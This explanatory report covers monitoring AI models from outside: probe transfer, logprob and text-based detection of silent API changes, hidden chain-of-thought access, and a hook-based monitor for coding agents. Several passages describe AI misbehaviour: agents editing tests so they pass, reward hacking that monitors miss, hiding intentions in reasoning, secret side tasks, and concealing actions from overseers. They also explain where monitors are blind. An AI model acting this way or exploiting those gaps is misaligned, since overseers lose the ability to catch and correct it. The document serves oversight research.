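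The loss is larger at a strict threshold. Sadeghi and Becker also measured the distance between the two classes' scores in standard deviations, and carried probes kept 65% to 79% of it. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 catches 63% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while a carried probe would catch only 28% to 41%.

Steering vectors were less reliable, keeping 44% to 93% of their effect. An auditor who carries over both tools will probably need to do more work on the steering vectors.

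Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a shared space that several models can use. They trained it on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B, and froze it. To add OLMo 2 7B, they trained only an adapter between OLMo and the shared space. Nine probes trained on the first four models had an average AUROC of 0.959 on OLMo, compared with 0.966 on the original four. The probe for bias transferred less well, scoring 0.853 on OLMo and at least 0.956 on the other models.

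Models had to pass a compatibility test before training to join the shared space. Those that passed matched at least 90% of texts correctly with a reference model, and the rest matched 5% or less. A builder who relied on the shared space could therefore find that a popular new model doesn't fit it at all. Transfer within a model family seems easier. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had already moved steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B.

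### The three costs of upkeep

After a new model release, the builder of a probe or an SAE has to collect new activations, check whether the labels still apply, and retest the alarm threshold.

Training a probe takes far less activation data than training an SAE. Shire and Kim trained each probe on at most 4,000 prompts. At 4,096 numbers per prompt and two bytes per number, one layer's activations take up at most about 33 megabytes. Gemma Scope 2 needed 110 petabytes because it covers so many layers and has to learn features for almost any text.

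Whether the labels still apply depends on what the probe detects. A request for nerve gas is harmful whichever model receives it, so a probe for harmful prompts can keep its old labels. Whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model would normally answer, so a builder who moves a lie detector to a new model has to find out that model's normal answers and relabel its replies. For a probe that detects questions a model can't answer, Sadeghi and Becker collected six answers to each of 4,000 questions from every model. Agreement between the models' labels was only 0.56 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an SAE, the labels are descriptions of features, and a small project may manage to check only a few of them. Kruger checked 50 per layer.

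Retesting the threshold takes some computing and many examples. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and moved the threshold to about the tenth-highest score. In all nine base-model tests, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. However, the probe on the new Mistral chat model then caught 35% of harmful prompts in one dataset, down from 40% before the update. An operator also needs labelled harmful prompts to detect that loss.

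Setting a stricter threshold requires many more examples. An operator who can accept only one false alarm in 10,000 would need 100,000 harmless prompts for ten to score above the threshold.

### Is retraining the easy part?

Duan's results support the view that probes are cheap to keep up. Duan recommends trying the map first and retraining only if it fails.

Shire and Kim found a problem with that order. They tested two kinds of map on 27 sets of tests each. The false-positive rate stayed off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 27 sets with one kind and in 13 with the other. The AUROC stayed high every time, so an operator who used one of these maps and checked only the AUROC could put a probe with a badly set threshold back into service.

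The validation view seems right, but validation takes much more work for some probes than for others. Validating a probe on prompts can mean rerunning a stored set of harmless and harmful examples, which takes mostly computer time. Validating a probe on a model's own conduct, such as lying, means producing and labelling new cases. The probe for unanswerable questions, for example, kept 89% to 96% of its above-chance AUROC when it was carried to another model, so it needed little repair. But Sadeghi and Becker could establish this only because they had labelled the new model's answers.

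Google has published an account of probes on its own models. Shire and Kim cite Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed the probes Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini. A company in Google's position can test a probe on a new model before any customer uses it. An outsider who puts a probe on Gemma can't start testing until the weights are released, and doesn't have Google's records of real misuse.

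An outsider who runs a downloaded model has one advantage. They can keep the old version in service until the probe has passed its tests on the new one. A customer who rents the model from a hosting company may not have that choice. Shire and Kim assume that the update arrives on someone else's schedule, as it could for a company whose model team and safety team don't coordinate.

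## Log probabilities and the detection of silent API changes

A customer who rents a model through an API may not know when it has changed. The provider can fine-tune the model, store its weights at lower precision to save money, or edit the system prompt, all without changing the model's name. A monitor's measured error rates apply to whatever was running at that endpoint (the address that serves one model) when the monitor's builder tested it, and they may not hold after a change.

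In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on X three times. Rogue employees were blamed for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite these cases in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) as a reason for outsiders to monitor endpoints themselves. Their group, at French public research institutes in Rennes and Toulouse, built a tool that does this for a few cents a year.

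### How logprob tracking works

The tool sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for a one-token reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. It repeats the request about once an hour and compares the log probabilities from two periods.

Logprobs vary slightly even when the model stays the same. A server processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. Two identical requests may also run on different hardware. The tool therefore averages each token's logprob over a period and then computes

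$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ in the first and second periods. If a token is missing from one reading's top list, the tool fills the gap with the lowest logprob in that reading.

Suppose two tokens have average logprobs of −0.40 and −1.60 in the first period, and −0.46 and −1.50 in the second. The differences are 0.06 and 0.10, so $S$ is 0.08.

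A permutation test shows whether 0.08 is more than noise. The tool pools the readings from both periods, splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates $S$. If the model hasn't changed, the real split should look like any other. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.08, the p-value is about 0.004, which is good evidence of a change.

In this example, the first token's probability fell from 67% to 63%. Someone who could only count how often the model wrote that token would need more than 2,000 replies from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% significance level.

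### Tests on altered models

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies, in the mildest case for one step on a single conversation. They altered others by removing weights or adding random noise. They compared logprob tracking with two methods that use only text.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
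|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra quiz is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 versus 0.802 to 0.944). The difference in cost is clear, and it matters because an earlier project, DailyBench, monitored five APIs with ordinary benchmarks at $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

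The yearly costs assume one reading per prompt every hour. Each test compared two sets of ten readings, so at $0.14 a year, collecting a full set after a change would take about ten hours.

Logprob tracking was also much better at finding small changes. It kept an AUROC of at least 0.9 when the researchers removed one weight in 1,024. The algebra quiz reached that level only when they removed one in 16, and model equality testing only when they removed half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, because it changes the model far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

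### Changes on live APIs

The group then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. No one outside the providers knew when a model had changed, so the researchers set a very strict standard instead of using p-values. They compared each day's readings with the next day's and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

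An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The study would not have reported the shift of 0.08 in the example, so it could find only large changes.

It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. The hosting company decides which files and software to run, so an open-weight model's public files don't guarantee customers a more stable service.

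OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no detected changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate, there would have been about six. Microsoft's Azure, which also serves OpenAI's models, had two changes on four endpoints, including one on GPT-4o. A customer's risk therefore seems to depend more on who serves the model than on who made it.

The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. One of the 37 changes was probably harmless. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a small edit to the tokenizer. An alert like this gives the operator a reason to rerun the tests on a monitor but doesn't show what went wrong.

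A second study by the same group provided better confirmation, using text alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one on 29 January. Despite the changelog entry, a program that kept requesting the old name would have received the new model's answers without an error message.

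### Which APIs return logprobs

When the group tested OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models from different providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned logprobs. At the time, those endpoints included every xAI model on OpenRouter and several from OpenAI. Logprob access for the leading closed models has since worsened.

| Developer | Newer models | Older models | An unsupported request |
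|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unreliable or refused for reasoning models | Top 20 tokens for GPT-4.1 | Usually produces an error |
| Google | None for Gemini 3 models | Conflicting reports for Gemini 2.5 | Produces an error |
| xAI | None from Grok 4.20 on | Top 8 tokens | Has no effect |
| Anthropic | None | None | Has no effect |

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, still lists logprobs for up to 20 tokens. It includes a general warning that newer reasoning models may not support every setting, but doesn't specify which models don't support logprobs. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but their tests gave mixed results. GPT-5.1 returned the top five tokens. GPT-5.2 and 5.4 returned one and failed when a developer asked for two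 or more, though another developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4. The person who started the thread had turned reasoning off.

Google withdrew a feature it had recently promoted. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs on Google's cloud platform in July 2025 and told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Later, users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests that had worked the day before now failed. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* (J_Kvt), a post on Google's forum, asked whether this was a bug. The reply stated, without giving a reason, that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs and that this is "WAI" ("working as intended").

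According to xAI's *Chat Completions* reference, models from Grok 4.20 onwards silently ignore requests for logprobs. Claude's OpenAI-compatible interface does the same. A monitor that relies on logprobs can therefore keep receiving normal replies while collecting no data, so it should raise an alarm when the logprobs are missing.

Unlike a probe, a logprob tracker needs only a new set of readings when the model changes, but a change to the API can disable it completely. Within a single hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. Requests for one token stopped working there, although they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

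### Why developers withhold them

Chauvin and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, one led by Nicholas Carlini and the other by Matthew Finlayson, that used logprobs to recover proprietary details of models behind APIs. These details included the hidden dimension (how many activations the model keeps per token) and the table of weights that turns the last layer's activations into logits.

The attack works because a model has far more logits than activations. Suppose a model turns 4,096 activations into 100,000 logits. Across all prompts, those logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An outsider who collects logits for enough prompts can count these independent ways and learn the hidden dimension.

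The other concern is distillation. If a model answers "yes", someone training a copy learns one word. If the API also shows that "yes" had a probability of 70% and "no" had 25%, they have much more to imitate. An article that O'Reilly republished accepts that hiding logprobs slows distillation, but still argues that developers should restore at least the top 20. Its main reason is reliability, since an application in medicine or law can use logprobs to detect when a model is unsure. Logprobs can also help an auditor detect lies.

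Both concerns are serious for an API that returns logprobs for every token of every reply, but much weaker for change detection, which needs logprobs for only one token from one prompt.

### A limited version

A developer could publish the top few logprobs for a single fixed prompt, rounded to one decimal place. Repeated queries would return the same logits apart from noise, so they wouldn't reveal the model's hidden dimension. One token of output would also be almost useless for distillation.

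Rounding would move each reading by at most 0.05, so it could change $S$ by at most 0.1. This would barely affect the search for changes above 1.0, but it could hide a shift of 0.08.

The bigger weakness is that the developer would know the prompt. A dishonest provider could store the old answer and keep returning it after replacing the model. Ordinary logprob tracking has a milder version of this problem, since a provider could learn to recognise the letter "x". Chauvin and colleagues argue that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That is probably true of a large cloud company, but an anonymous reseller has less reputation to lose.

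OpenAI and xAI already document an even simpler option, a response field called "system_fingerprint". It contains a short code that is meant to change when the system serving the model changes. The code reveals nothing about the model's design, but the provider decides when to change it. Customers can therefore use it to learn only about updates the provider is willing to report, and need an independent test to detect the rest.

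Providers could also track logprobs on their own servers, where access isn't a problem, and this might help them find accidental changes. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Detecting changes from text

The group's text-only method, B3IT, looks for prompts where two tokens tie as the most likely next token. Its sensitivity comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature magnifies small differences between logits.

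Suppose two tokens both have a logit of 5.00, so the model picks each half the time. A small update then lowers one logit to 4.95. At a temperature of 1, the split becomes 51% to 49%, which is very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it becomes 99.3% to 0.7%, and the model nearly always writes the same token.

B3IT finds these prompts by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get different answers. Rounding and small fluctuations between runs make exact ties common enough to find, although in theory they should almost never happen. Of 131 live endpoints, 78% had at least one such prompt.

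To check for a change, B3IT sends five of these prompts three times each. If the model hasn't changed, a prompt with an even tie would still give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks, so one prompt isn't enough. All five would do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

On altered copies of nine small models, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year, while the best other text-only method scored 0.61 at the same price. The $2.20 pays for a complete check every hour. One logprob reading an hour costs $0.14 a year, and ten would cost about $1.40. Where B3IT works, then, losing logprobs adds very little to an outside builder's costs.

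B3IT may not work on the newest closed models. It requires access to the first token a model writes, and it failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. It also works best at temperature 0, and the documentation for Claude is inconsistent about whether that setting is allowed. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page gives a range of 0 to 1, while the Chinese version of the page states that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value below 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* also lists temperature as a setting that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports. The field study wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it covered only cheap endpoints.

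*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Hong Kong and Shenzhen, presents a test that does not need a low temperature. It is designed for customers of relays, resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models and can secretly substitute a cheaper one. The test consists of five simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as a choice of number, letter or colour. When models choose "at random", they tend to favour certain answers, and these tendencies differ from model to model.

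Suppose the real model picks 7 in 700 of 1,000 replies, and the relay's model picks it in 20 of 50. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts with those expected if both models had the same habits, gives a p-value of less than 1 in 100,000. The method then combines the p-values from the five questions:

$$T_C = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T_C$$

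This formula gives the most weight to very small p-values. If four questions have a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.001, the combined value is 0.005. One revealing question is therefore enough to detect a substitute model, even if the relay recognises the other four and sends them to the real model.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, at a temperature of 1 and with reasoning turned off or as low as possible. With 50 answers per question, an audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The test's average accuracy was above 99.5% for all four models in the cost analysis, but 15 of every 16 cases were substitutions, so this figure is weak evidence about false alarms. The test's target false-alarm rate is 5%, so a customer who ran it every day on Claude Sonnet 5.5 would pay about $17.50 a year and could expect a false alarm roughly every three weeks,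 unless they set a stricter threshold.

The same test could compare current answers from a developer's own API with answers saved months earlier. But Miao and colleagues tried it only on complete swaps of one model for another, which are much easier to detect than light fine-tuning of the same model. They also found that changing a setting, such as adding a system prompt, could trigger the alarm for some models. Such an alarm is still useful to a customer who has validated a monitor on that endpoint, because a new system prompt can also change the model's behaviour.

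## Hidden reasoning in the Claude and OpenAI APIs

B3IT, a change detector, can fail on a reasoning model because the model's first token belongs to its chain of thought, which many APIs hide. Hiding the reasoning hinders a monitor that looks for misbehaviour even more, since the reasoning can reveal why an agent took an action that looks harmless.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shows customers the raw reasoning of its current models. Both can return an encrypted copy instead, and in 2026 both tightened the rules on how customers can use it. The companies want to stop competitors from training on the reasoning, but the rules affect auditors too.

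### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

When a coding agent edits an automated test and the test then passes, the agent may have corrected a mistake in the test, or it may have been unable to fix the program and changed the test to hide that. The edit can look identical in both cases, but a reader could easily tell them apart if the agent's reasoning said "this test expects the wrong date format" or "I can't get this working, so I'll change what the test expects."

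OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors that read a model's reasoning with monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting. Letting a monitor reason for longer also helped more when it could read the model's reasoning.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times. In some examples, running more loops shortened the final answer, which no longer mentioned a hint discussed openly in the reasoning. A monitor that could not see the reasoning therefore had less information.

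Monitors can miss bad behavior even when they see all of a model's reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on flawed rewards, which they learned to exploit, and gave monitors the models' full reasoning. It scored the monitors with g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad cases caught by the share of harmless cases passed. A coin flip gets 0.25, and the best monitor got 0.34. Most of the errors were missed exploits, where the reasoning looked like an honest attempt at the task. Replacing a weak monitor with a stronger one raised the score by only about 0.1.

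Monitors also have difficulty checking an argument without the correct answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight monitors on 237 written solutions to hard physics questions. Their average balanced accuracy at detecting errors was 0.637, and it rose to 0.796 when they were also given the correct answer. Most of that gain came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The monitors showed no sign of improving on solutions with a right answer but a flaw in the middle, which are closer to an agent that finishes its task by cheating.

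The reasoning of the newest models may also be less informative. Early in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of 13 models that were given instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. None complied more than 15.4% of the time. In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning substantially better than earlier models and is substantially harder to monitor, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

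Davies and Bearman argue that outsiders' loss of access to the reasoning matters even if the reasoning is becoming less useful, because outsiders who can't read it have to rely on the developer to tell them when it stops being useful. This seems stronger than the opposing argument that access matters less as the reasoning loses its value.

### From full text to an empty field

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from the start. When it released o1-preview in September 2024, it charged customers for reasoning tokens that the API didn't return (Willison, *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, 2024). Anthropic returned the full reasoning at first, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but returned a summary with the Claude 4 models (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026).

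Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation as of November 2026, states, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." For Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, the API also omits its summary of the reasoning by default.

| Model | Reasoning a customer can read |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | None through the API |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All of it |
| Claude 4 to 4.6 | A summary |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later models | A summary, if the request asks for one |
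| GPT-6.2 Astra | A summary, if the request asks for one |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | All of it |

OpenAI may also require an organisation to verify its identity before it can get summaries from the latest models.

A builder who wrote a monitor for Claude 3.7 has therefore had to adapt it twice, first to summaries and then to a field that is empty by default. The second change is easy to miss because replies still include the reasoning field, but it contains no text if an operator moves from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 without changing the display setting. An alarm for empty fields would catch this. A logprob tracker needs a similar alarm for missing logprobs.

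Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole chain of thought, and can also edit the text and have the model continue from there. Tests of whether reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, depend on this. Davies and Bearman describe three kinds:

- A cue test slips a hint into the question, such as a professor's opinion, and checks whether the reasoning admits to using it.
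- A perturbation test changes or removes part of the reasoning to find out whether the answer gets worse.
- A paraphrasing test rewords the reasoning. If performance drops, the exact wording was carrying information that a reader wouldn't notice.

The last two are impossible on a closed model that accepts its reasoning back only in encrypted form. A cue test is possible with a summary, but if the summary doesn't mention the hint, the tester can't tell whether the model left it out or the summariser did.

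Other companies' restrictions have affected even OpenAI. Although newer Claude models were already on the market, its 2025 comparison used outside models whose full reasoning was accessible: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

### Whether a summary is good enough

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of misbehaviour monitors that read summaries of a model's reasoning and monitors that read the raw reasoning. This gap is strange, because most outside monitors of closed models can get only the summaries.

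*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a summary of a model's reasoning may cut hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Suppose an agent considers deleting a log, worries that someone will notice, and decides to rename it instead. "Reorganising the log files" would be a fair summary of the result, but it would give a monitor no reason to flag it. The paper leaves measuring what summaries lose to future work. Anthropic says its summaries, which a separate model writes, preserve the key ideas.

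The closest experiments tested predicting correctness and solving logic problems rather than monitoring. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Algaba and others on predicting whether a model's answer is correct, in which the benefit of summaries and full traces depended heavily on the strength of the reader and on whether the reader could see the prompt. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people logic problems along with a model's answer, and some of them also got its reasoning or a summary. People with the summary did about as well as people with only the answer. Solving a logic problem differs from catching a dishonest agent, so this result provides little evidence about monitors.

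*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used OpenAI models to assess cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens per case, but their reasoning summaries came back empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under three prompts. The researchers decided that there was nothing reliable to score and evaluated only the final answers.

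Outsiders could run the missing test on an open-weight agent with known misbehaviour. They could have another model summarise the agent's reasoning, then give one monitor the summaries and another the originals. The exact loss of evidence would differ because the summariser wouldn't be Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but the result would show which kinds of evidence summaries tend to omit.

### How preserved thinking works

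Reading the reasoning is one kind of access. Another is being able to rerun a conversation with something changed and have the model keep the reasoning it had before. Anthropic restricted this in 2026 with a feature that Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article, describes for customers. It works like this:

1. The customer's program sends a system prompt, a list of tools and the user's message.
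2. Claude reasons, then replies or asks to use a tool. The API returns the reasoning as a "thinking block", with the full text in encrypted form.
3. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the conversation and sends everything back, including the thinking block. Claude needs the block to pick up its earlier reasoning.
4. The API checks that the system prompt, the tools and every message before the block are the same as when Claude produced it.
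5. If they are, the API decrypts the block and Claude continues with its earlier reasoning available.
6. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. A developer can choose to have the API drop the affected blocks instead, and Claude then answers without them.

The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because most distillation-related abuse comes from them. This is a little arbitrary for researchers, since a lab that signed up in September loses the reasoning when it edits an Opus 5.5 transcript and a lab with an older account doesn't.

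OpenAI has a similar check from GPT-6.2 onwards. If a customer edits something that came before a piece of reasoning, the API drops that reasoning and gives the cause in its response. The check is slightly more lenient, because deleting a whole item doesn't by itself trigger it.

### Which research methods it affects

Suppose an agent deletes a database on its tenth step, and an auditor suspects it did so because a line in the system prompt made the task look like a test. To find out, the auditor would remove the line, keep the first nine steps and have the agent redo the tenth. But the system prompt comes before all nine earlier thinking blocks, so changing it makes them all fail the check.

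If the auditor lets the API drop the thinking blocks, the agent acts without its earlier plans. If its tenth step then changes, the cause could be either the missing line or the missing reasoning. The auditor could instead rerun the task from the beginning, but the new run may never reach the same situation. Changing the result of the ninth step would work, because no thinking block comes after it. The check therefore interferes most with experiments that change something early and hold the rest fixed.

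Researchers also use prefilling, in which they write part of a model's output and the model continues from there. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues note in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that alignment tests, jailbreak tests and control protocols often rely on it. Claude 4.6 and later models reject replies that a customer has prefilled. This rule is separate from preserved thinking and applies to old accounts too. It matters because the most effective tool in *AuditBench* needed similar control over how a model's text begins. Researchers can still insert made-up earlier turns as plain text, but those turns contain no reasoning.

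Monitors that clean up an agent's history have a related problem. Suppose a monitor finds that an email the agent read an hour ago contained a hidden instruction, and removes it. The technical documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*, tells developers to remove every thinking block after the first place the removed text appeared, so the agent continues without the last hour of its reasoning. A monitor can avoid this by checking the email before Claude reads it, or by adding a warning at the end of the conversation and leaving the rest unchanged.

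Investigators are also limited because thinking blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that created them or in a linked one. If the financial firm in the earlier example used one of these models and gave its transcripts to a regulator, the regulator could send them to Claude from its own account and get a normal reply, without an error message. But Claude would be replying without the reasoning that led to the assistant's unauthorised transaction. The regulator would find this out only by checking the API's list of dropped blocks.

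### The case for hiding reasoning

OpenAI explained in 2024 why it hid the reasoning, in a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer. It wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which requires the model to express its thoughts freely. OpenAI therefore couldn't train the reasoning to follow its policies, and it didn't want to show users text that might be unacceptable. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Willison called the decision "a big step backwards" for people who need to know how a model handled their prompt.

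The monitoring argument deserves more credit than it usually gets. Davies and Bearman point to research in which penalising certain content in the reasoning taught models to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. If every customer could read the raw text, a company would have a strong commercial reason to train its models to produce presentable reasoning, which could make the reasoning useless for monitoring. This is a good reason to withhold the reasoning from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a few auditors who have agreed to keep it confidential.

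Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, which is training a rival model on another model's outputs. The reasoning is especially valuable for this because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Anthropic describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and warns that the resulting models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. In September 2026, the US government accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models.

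Hiding the reasoning won't end distillation, because a rival can still train on the replies. Anthropic claims only that preserved thinking makes distillation harder. That is still useful, and a provider can't easily tell an auditor from a distiller when anyone with a credit card can use its API.

Anthropic's other reason is privacy. An employee might paste a colleague's medical note into a conversation, Claude might repeat details in its reasoning, and the employee might later delete the note and share the transcript. The encrypted block could still contain those details, but the employee wouldn't think to remove it because it is unreadable. Tying the block to one account protects the colleague. That is a good reason for the rule, but it doesn't explain why the employee's own company, which already had the note, can't read the reasoning.

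### What auditors lose, and some ways to give it back

*Beyond Training* (2026) calls monitoring by OpenAI's API customers structurally limited, because they get summaries of the model's reasoning and never the raw traces. Davies and Bearman checked published disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for five indicators, including how readable the reasoning is and how much reading it improves on watching actions alone. Each indicator had been reported by at least one lab, but no lab had reported all five. Most of the figures came from private tests, so outsiders would struggle to repeat them.

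Davies and Bearman want developers to give raw reasoning through the API, under clear terms, to qualified third parties, including governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the labs. A version of this seems practical, since OpenAI already verifies organisations before it releases some summaries. An audit might need a few thousand traces, so the provider could cap each researcher's allowance and look into anyone who wanted far more, though traces could still leak. Deciding who qualifies would be harder. A university probably would, while a two-person startup that sells a monitor probably wouldn't, and a lab that controls access could refuse its critics.

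Access on request would suit investigations after something has gone wrong. A customer who has kept the transcripts already holds the full reasoning in encrypted form, and the provider can decrypt it. The firm could ask Anthropic to decrypt the blocks around the unauthorised transaction for a named investigator. Distillers would gain very little from a few dozen blocks. Several labs have already given the nonprofit METR raw chains of thought for a pilot risk assessment, and Google DeepMind has said it may release traces when a specific purpose justifies it. Access on request would not help with live monitoring, because someone has to suspect a problem before they can ask.

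A provider could also run an outsider's monitor on its own servers. The outsider would submit a prompt or a small program, the provider would apply it to the raw reasoning, and the customer would receive only a score. This resembles sending a probe to NDIF instead of downloading the activations. A score for each trace reveals very little of the text, as long as the monitor can't return free-form comments that quote it.

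This may be the best option for a monitor that has to run all the time, but it has drawbacks. The builder couldn't read the reasoning behind a false alarm, which would make the monitor hard to improve. The builder would also have to trust the provider to run it on the real reasoning, and to keep running it. OpenAI has said that its own chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

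For now, some builders do not depend on reasoning. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that reading an agent's reasoning helped when the agent mentioned a secret side task there but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The researchers still used actions as their main input because the reasoning might be unavailable or untrue.

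## Watcher, an outside monitor for coding agents

Watcher, a product of Apollo Research, checks the actions a coding agent proposes and stops dangerous ones before they run. It works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Because it can see what the agent is about to do, it doesn't need the underlying model's weights or raw chain of thought. Apollo is best known for research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its users don't share. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) first announced Watcher in February, describing a tool that flagged failures, with blocking planned for later.

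The share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or move money rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026). In March, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it.

### What a hook shows the monitor

Claude Code and Codex usually run on the developer's own computer. Both support hooks, which are pieces of the customer's own software that run at set moments. (They are unrelated to the hooks in vLLM-Lens.) In Claude Code, the process works like this:

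1. Claude asks to use a tool, for example to run a command that deletes a folder.
2. Claude Code pauses and sends the hook the tool's name, the exact command and some details of the session.
3. Watcher combines these with the conversation so far, which Claude Code saves on the computer, and scores the action.
4. The hook returns a decision. In the format that Anthropic documents, it can allow the action, deny it or have Claude Code ask the developer. After a denial, Claude gets the reason and can try something safer.

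Watcher reviews less in advance when it monitors Codex. According to Apollo Research's *Supported agents*, Codex asks for approval when a command looks dangerous or reaches outside the project's workspace, and Watcher reviews those requests. Routine work inside the workspace runs without approval, and Watcher records it.

Claude Code doesn't send the hook the name of the model that proposed the action, although Codex does. *RAIL Guard* found that some models take unsafe actions more often than others, and a monitor can't adjust for that without the model's name.

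When several Codex agents work together, most of their messages to each other are encrypted, and only the model's provider can read them. If a lead agent tells a helper to clear out an old database, for example, Watcher gets the helper's request to delete the database but not the instruction that would explain it.

Watcher's record of what people decided can also be wrong. If a developer approves a command in Claude Code and then interrupts it, Watcher records a refusal, because Claude Code reports interruptions and refusals in the same way. The command may already have changed files, so an investigator who trusted the record would wrongly conclude that it never ran.

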